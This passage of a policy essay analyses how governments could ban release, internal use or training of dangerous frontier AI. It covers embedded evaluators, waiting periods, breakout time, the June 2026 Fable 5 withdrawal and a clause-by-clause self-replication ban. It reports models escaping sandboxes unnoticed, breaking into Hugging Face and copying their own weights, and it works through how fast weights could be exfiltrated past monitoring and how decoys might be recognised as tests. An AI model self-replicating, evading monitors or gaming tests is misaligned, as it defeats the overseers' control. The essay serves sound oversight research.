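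This circularity is less of a problem for the biggest developers, because every regulator knows that OpenAI and Google train large models and can start asking questions there. But the regulator may not know which models they have, and New York's register of developers won't include that information. A law could require each developer to register every model above a certain training size within, say, a week of finishing it, even if nobody outside the company would ever use it. The regulator would then know what to ask for, though small adaptations would still go unregistered.

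Even a complete register would leave officials relying on what companies report. California and New York receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials a way to check them. Checking them would require someone with access inside the company.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, companies should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure it does not hack into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside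 auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should read the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Because the monitoring starts with training, the accord covers unreleased models more clearly than most statutes do. But it creates no legal duties; Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open turning its steps into law later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

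The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Either a week spent reading policy documents or a year of work on the premises could apparently satisfy the pledge.

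### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) had already made a more demanding promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

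The evaluation company Apollo Research gives the technical argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every server where a model runs, and testing the model itself would not reveal a gap in that coverage.

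Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

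OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

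These pilots fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the program much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the program plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. OpenAI could narrow its promise within two months because no law held it to the original.

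*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a harsher criticism that applies even to the access Anthropic granted, though it was written a month before that access began. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

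The point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome report, but Anthropic can end METR's access. The concern that METR is too friendly to criticize the company is easier to judge, because METR has since published several reviews.

### What the reviews found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as those on sale. It treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. If that is right, laws whose main duties begin at release leave companies to manage most of this danger themselves.

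METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report because they started before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. Anthropic also had the right to veto this review, but it didn't use that right and removed nothing.

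The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator should worry about this despite the "low" verdict, since limited capabilities won't keep the risk low once models are stronger.

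The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They needed only an unredacted document to reach that view, which is a good argument for giving regulators the full assessments instead of quarterly summaries.

In November METR published the results of its much deeper access, and found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A fully captive auditor would probably not have reached that conclusion. But the threshold is less firm than it sounds, because Anthropic sets it and had revised it since the previous risk report.

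Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR was free to disclose them and to say whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing its contents. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to weigh it. Access to evidence solves the problem of missing information, but people with the same information can still disagree about how to interpret it.

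These reviews assess broad risks. Checking whether a company complies with a ban on a listed behavior is narrower, and closer to Apollo Research's work on whether models undermine their controls during internal use. For self-replication, an evaluator could search the company's logs for unexplained copies of weights, interview the engineers who run the servers, and test the version that staff use. If the OpenAI pilots started when the assessors announced them, Transluce's should end around the new year and Apollo Research's in March 2027.

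### Amodei's proposals for a law

On November 30 Amodei proposed turning some of these voluntary steps into federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models.
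- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would limit how fast capabilities advance, so that safety work could keep up.

Requiring an assessment before any internal use of a new frontier model would end the dispute over what "extensively" means. Making evaluators compulsory would also partly address the Gyges problem, because a company could no longer end the evaluators' access at will. It would still matter who chose and paid the evaluators.

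Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Officials could then ban training case by case, without a list of prohibited behaviors. Because forecasts of a model's behavior are poor, they would have better grounds for stopping a run after early versions of the model misbehaved, or for keeping a finished model out of use, than for blocking a run before it started.

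Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He wants states to remain free to go further than federal rules in most areas, and companies that obey those rules to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. But he objects to Amodei's larger strategy of keeping Anthropic at the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, because this also encourages them to race.

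Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three principles and the power to block models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) concedes that officials would face contested judgments because risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He thinks capping the computing that companies use for AI research would slow progress more reliably than blocking models at capability thresholds.

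Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

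### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen considerably. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic's wait applies after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", and covers research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference between the two waiting periods to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race.

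Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would keep its researchers from using the newest model about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait 75% of the time. During the wait they would still have the previous model, so research would continue at roughly its old pace.

Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes that the rule covers every small improvement,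 whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

A developer could exploit that wording by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant alone. A better rule would compare each version with the last one that had completed its wait, so that small gains add up. Drafters would also have to decide which research by a model counts as building its successor. Fixing a bug in the company's billing software plainly would not count, but fixing one in software shared by the safety and training teams might.

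Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says the delay freed staff for security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over competitors while its other research continues.

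An evaluator inside the company could check a waiting period fairly easily, because the training records show when the run finished and the access logs show which teams used the model afterwards. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to check, because a company that waits 90 days may release its model on the same day as one that doesn't wait.

### Whether rival states could accept evaluators

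Amodei's September plan ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. The simplest way to extend the evaluators' role would be for American evaluators to work inside Chinese developers and Chinese evaluators inside American ones, but neither government is likely to accept this.

METR's staff saw information that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors, but Anthropic only needed to keep it from being published, which it could do with redactions. An evaluator working for a rival state would report to a government that wants its own developers to move faster, and redactions can't remove what the evaluator remembers. American and Soviet missile inspectors stayed outside the factory, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access would, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, see enough to detect cheating but far too much for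 the inspected state to allow.

Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and share their conclusions. This would protect the secrets but leave each side relying on the other's word. Gyges doubts METR's independence from Anthropic, and Chinese officials would have stronger reasons to doubt its independence from the United States. American officials would be at least as suspicious of evaluators approved by the Chinese government. Evaluators from a third country might help, if both sides could find people with the skills and no strong loyalty to either.

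A narrower arrangement has a better chance. The two governments could agree on a few questions, such as whether any model had copied its weights without permission since a given date, and let foreign inspectors see only the evidence needed to answer them. The inspectors would still need a way to test the weights without copying them, and some assurance that the developer had shown them every model.

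Incident reports are easier to share, because an account of how a model broke out of its test environment can warn a rival without teaching it how to train a better one. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. The hotline would depend on each side reporting its own failures, and a government may be too embarrassed to do so even when it has no secret to protect.

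## Combining the bans and responding to a breach

Whoever writes a ban also has to ask how much time there would be to act if someone broke it. Nuclear negotiators use the term breakout time for how long an apparently compliant country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For an AI ban, it is the time a party needs to go from apparent compliance to having the forbidden thing in use. Other parties can prevent a breakout only if

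*d* + *r* < *b*,

where *b* is the breakout time, *d* is how long they take to notice, and *r* is how long they take to decide and act.

### Hours against months

Under a release ban, a developer may lawfully hold the finished model, so *b* is tiny. The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 30, 2026, and the company put the model back on sale the next day. A developer breaking a release ban could presumably release its model as quickly.

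Under a working training ban, the party must first train such a model. The 145,000-chip training run described earlier takes about 100 days, and post-training adds more time. If inspectors need 30 days to notice the run and governments need another 30 to act, governments can stop it about 40 days before it finishes.

| Ban | Time since the party decided to break it | What the party has done | Who could notice | What a response can still do |
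|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Within a day | Opened a public API | Anyone who buys access | End further use |
| Release | Within a day | Given a few customers private access | Those customers, or the public after a leak | End further use, perhaps months late |
| Release | Within a day | Published the weights | Anyone | Very little |
| Training | Day 1 | Started a large run | Inspectors with meters or network taps, and staff | Stop the run before a useful model exists |
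| Training | Day 100 | Finished pretraining | The same people | Seal or delete the weights |
| Training | Some weeks later | Finished post-training | Staff, and testers with access to the model | The same, unless someone has already copied or used it |

The 100 days apply only to a party that starts from scratch. A party that already has a capable model without the listed behavior may be able to add that behavior with a few minutes of fine-tuning, which is too fast for inspectors to catch. A ban on training models with a listed behavior therefore gives months of warning only if it also limits who may hold strong models. A cap on all large training runs can limit who holds future strong models, and this is the best argument for a cap that also stops harmless runs.

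Governments may also be slow to respond to what they find. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it didn't leave the treaty until 2019. If two governments took five years to settle an accusation about AI training, a breakout time of 100 days would hardly help. An agreement would need to specify what each side may do after a finding, and how soon. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and visa bans against countries that won't cooperate and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

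Under a release ban, a rival state's breakout time may be zero, because its military can lawfully use a model from the state's own laboratory on the day training ends.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Closing an API is the fastest remedy for an unlawful release, and the US government tried something similar in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

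At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, which took a few hours.

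Despite the speed, the letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but its order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

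It was doubtful whether answering a foreigner's prompt counted as an export. Under US rules, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it. But a customer who sends a prompt never sees the weights, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation (training another model on its answers). According to the essay, however, the same rules exclude software in the form a computer runs, even though skilled programmers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

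Rozenshtein (2026) finds the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and notes that this was the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. He thinks the law fits model weights best. But a control on weights alone would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers and not to its API customers, while a release ban would do nearly the opposite. A government that wants to ban releases would be wise to pass a law that explicitly covers them.

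The order did not forbid American staff to use the models. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for "all users", but it discussed customers in its statements and did not mention its American employees' use. Some staff probably kept running Fable 5, since over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter for it and measured how well the filter worked. The restriction on internal use also depended on nationality rather than danger. The German broadcaster DW cites a New York Times report that the order could keep Anthropic's employees in Canada or Britain from using the models, while a colleague in San Francisco could have kept using them for any purpose.

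Even the withdrawal from customers had gaps. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. The letter had named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A release ban that identifies models by behavior, and also covers models closely related to one that fails, would leave fewer such gaps.

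The government let some American organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Both models were back on July 1, 19 days after the order. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

The two sides never agreed on how dangerous the original flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, an article in Foreign Policy In Focus (2026), argues that the restriction was hard to sustain for this reason.

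A written test could have settled much of this dispute. The cyberattack clause drafted earlier would have required the inspector to show that Fable 5 carried out attacks on request more often than the permitted rate. Finding flaws in a codebase for its owner might not have counted toward that rate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold or formal testing process. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework the administration developed for later models was still unpublished in October. The episode is good evidence that a government can shut down a hosted model in an evening, but it gives little reason to expect that officials will choose the right one.

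### Stopping use, deleting weights and recalling copies

Customers notice immediately when a company closes a public API, but outsiders can't see whether a company has obeyed a regulator's order to stop using a model internally. The regulator would have to rely on access logs and people inside the company for evidence.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. Unlike the June order, this power could reach a model that has no customers. CyberScoop warns that shutdown switches won't be a simple fix. A switch works only on computers the developer controls,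 and somebody has to know when to use it. OpenAI's models spent four days unchecked on the internet, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Deleting the weights is a more lasting remedy, but a developer can prove it only for storage that inspectors know about. An inspector could fill a drive with random data and then ask the developer to return all of it. If the developer had kept the old weights on that drive, some of the random data wouldn't have fit, and the developer couldn't return all of it. This test covers only the drives inspected, and a trillion-parameter model's weights would fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

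American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photographs. A regulator enforcing such an order relies mostly on sworn statements and the risk of punishment for lying. That is reasonable when a company would gain little from a hidden copy because it couldn't sell products based on it, but much less reassuring when a government wants to keep a model for secret use.

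Deletion also can't be undone if the order turns out to be a mistake. If the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to delete Fable 5 on June 12, the company would have had nothing to restore on July 1. A regulator could first order the developer to encrypt the weights and give a court part of the key, and order deletion only after an appeal. Encryption would also lengthen the breakout time, because the developer could not release the encrypted copy without the court's part of the key. The arrangement would fail if an unencrypted copy existed elsewhere.

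None of this works for open weights, because nobody can recall them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Downloading a terabyte at one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. If the files stay up for one day, a regulator should assume copies exist in many countries.

A government can still order websites to remove the model's files and cloud companies not to run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These steps would make casual use less convenient, but someone with a copy and suitable chips could keep using the model.

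| Remedy | Speed | How others can check it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a public API | Hours | Try to use the model | Internal use, stored weights, private access |
| Stop internal use | Hours, once someone notices the problem | Access logs, evaluators, staff | Stored weights |
| Seal the weights | Days | Inspect the known copies | Hidden copies |
| Delete the weights | Days, plus any appeal | Inspect the known drives | Hidden copies, and the knowledge of how to train the model again |
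| Take down open weights | Hours for each website | Search for the files | Every copy already downloaded |

### Asking a court to stop development

In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to intervene much earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco on November 12. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) says the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

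The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The complaint alleges that unlawful practices include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. It quotes the companies' executives on how dangerous the technology could be. A day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

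The June order concerned two named models, and Anthropic could comply by switching them off. An injunction against development would have to define what counts as a new model and when its development begins, a problem the ABM Treaty also had. Forbidding all further training would prevent the companies from retraining existing models to make them safer. But if the judge allowed improvements to existing models, the companies could continue most of their research by describing the results as updates.

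The plaintiffs also need standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, and a general danger to humanity does not easily meet that requirement. An injunction would bind only the defendants, so a developer in China or an American company that nobody had sued could continue.

But unlike most of the rules on unreleased models, a lawsuit lets plaintiffs demand internal documents and question employees under oath if it gets past the early motions. They might learn more about internal training than California learns from its quarterly summaries, though a judge would probably keep much of the evidence confidential. The case could matter for this reason even if no injunction follows. It will almost certainly take longer than Anthropic took to obey the Commerce Department, which it did within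 hours.

### What each ban encourages

A developer banned from releasing its strongest model still has good reason to use it internally. Customers, researchers and rival states would then judge the state of AI from weaker models, while the developer used the stronger one to build its next. Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before its announcement. If a ban had held it back for another year, outsiders' knowledge of what AI could do would have been more than a year out of date.

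Something similar can happen without a formal ban. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that under government pressure, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few users vetted by the federal government. The vetted users gain an advantage over everyone else, and independent researchers have less to study. A rival government that can't see the model may assume the worst and speed up its own AI development.

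This objection has good replies. Companies pay for expensive training partly with revenue from customers, so a company that can't sell its models will struggle to pay for the next one. This does not restrain a state laboratory or a company whose investors are willing to wait. A narrow release ban also holds a model back only until the developer removes the dangerous behavior. The new filter for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, so a company would usually do better to fix a model than to hide it. Some of the proposals discussed earlier would also require developers to disclose what their internal models can do, so outsiders would at least know how large the lead was.

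The June withdrawal could have discouraged candor in another way. Amazon's researchers found a flaw, and a few days later hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. The next customer to find a flaw may not report it if its business depends on the model. A release ban should give a developer a fixed time to repair an ordinary flaw, and require immediate withdrawal only when the behavior exceeds a published level of danger.

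A training ban encourages developers to hide the training itself. They could use smaller sites, tell fewer people, or move the work to a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they thought the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

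The usual reply is that hiding a training project slows it down. A project limited to 1,000 chips would need almost 40 years for the run that takes 145,000 chips 100 days. It would also have trouble recruiting, buying equipment and selling its product. Better algorithms would shorten the 40 years considerably, but a hidden project would still be far behind an open one. I find this convincing for frontier pretraining. But secrecy barely hinders fine-tuning, so a training ban might lead people to make small adaptations in secret without making them any rarer. It could even make them more dangerous, since people who fear prosecution won't report an accident.

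### Self-replication, clause by clause

Self-replication shows how the rules could fit together, because a model can do it before anyone releases it. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) put two open-weight models on a machine that held their own weights and told them to replicate. Meta's Llama model made a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in 90%. This was an easy version of the task because nothing guarded the weights.

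*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into getting resources, taking the model's weights, running them on new machines, and persisting on those machines. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That model could rent cloud computers and steal weakly protected weights, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that two newer models had passed more than 60% of its replication tests. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

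Those scores are about a year old, and today's models are far more capable. The institute's more recent sandbox tests, in which Mythos 5.2 sometimes escaped without alerting the monitor, cover one of the necessary steps. All these tests measure capability, because someone had asked the model to do the task. A ban on the behavior needs a different test, in which the model is given ordinary work and has an opportunity to copy itself that nobody mentions.

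The three clauses can share a definition. A model attempts self-replication if it tries to copy its own weights to a machine where no authorized person has approved a copy, and its task does not call for copying them. Compressed and retrained versions count as its own weights. Failed attempts count too, because otherwise a model would pass whenever the tester's security blocked the copying. Opening a second session through an ordinary API does not count, because it copies no weights.

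**The release clause** could read:

> A developer may not give anyone outside its corporate group access to a model, directly or through a product, if the model as supplied attempts self-replication in more than 1 in 1,000 trials of the tasks in the schedule. Before publishing weights, the developer must have an approved tester run the schedule, including the retraining it lists.

An inspector who buys API access can't directly test whether a model would steal its own weights, because the weights stay on the developer's servers, out of reach of the environment where the model does the inspector's tasks. Tests for cyberattacks don't have this problem. The inspector can instead plant a decoy, a large file labeled as the model's weights, next to a password for an unused server. If each trial takes an hour, 50 machines can finish 3,000 trials in two and a half days. But a model might recognize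 the decoy as a test, or copy a file it would never have found in real life. If the model's weights are open, the inspector can use the actual weights instead of a decoy.

**The internal-use clause** matters most for this behavior:

A developer that gives a model tools or a network connection must keep the model's weights where those tools cannot reach them, limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights, and log every copy. After any attempt at self-replication, the developer must disconnect the model within one hour and notify the regulator within 24 hours. The developer may reconnect the model only after an outside evaluator has confirmed the cause and the repair.

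The limit on traffic gives people time to respond. On a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte of weights can leave in about 13 minutes, before OpenAI's monitoring system is due to send its alert. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes more than nine days. If the model first compressed its weights to half the size, it would take about four and a half days, only slightly longer than OpenAI's models were loose in July. A 10-megabit connection can still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, so the model could answer many people at once. Developers need to move weights quickly between their own sites, and they could use a separate channel that requires two people's approval.

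**The training clause** can then be narrow:

> No person may train or adapt a model to copy itself onto computers without their owners' permission. A developer whose model tries to copy itself in a scheduled test must stop training it within 24 hours, notify the regulator, and seal every snapshot that shows the behavior. The developer may resume training from the last snapshot that passed.

This approach combines the purpose offense with the duty to stop, as described earlier. Licensed researchers who build replicating models would also need an isolated network.

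| Clause | Evidence of a breach | Who could obtain it | Likely delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Repeated attempts to copy a decoy, or the real weights if they are open | Any customer, including a rival state | Days for a public API, months or longer for private access | Close access until the model passes a new test; almost nothing for open weights |
| Internal use | Logs of copies and traffic, incident reports, staff accounts | The developer, an embedded evaluator, a domestic regulator | About an hour if monitoring works, days if it fails | Disconnect the model and search for copies |
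| Training for the purpose | Training data, code, messages | Police with a warrant, or an informant | Months | Prosecution and seizure |
| Failing to stop after a test | Test records and snapshots | A domestic regulator or an embedded evaluator | Up to the time between inspections | A fine, sealed snapshots, a return to an earlier one |

Suppose a company asks its new coding model to speed up software tests. At 2:00 a.m. the model finds an administrator's password and starts sending its weights to a rented server. The monitoring system raises an alert at 2:30, and an engineer disconnects the model at 3:00. At 10 megabits a second, it has sent 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of its weights. The company reports the attempt that day. Its evaluator then tests the snapshots and finds that the behavior began in the last week of post-training, so the company seals the later snapshots and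 resumes training from an earlier one. A release ban alone would not have required any of this, because no customer ever had access to the model.

If the whole file had escaped, the authorities would have to look for computers able to run it. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means a data center or a cloud company. The law could require cloud companies to check who is renting that many chips, and to shut down an unauthorized copy when the developer reports one. A smaller model would be much harder to find. The two models that Pan and colleagues tested each have about 70 billion parameters, and at one byte per parameter, either would fit on one such chip.
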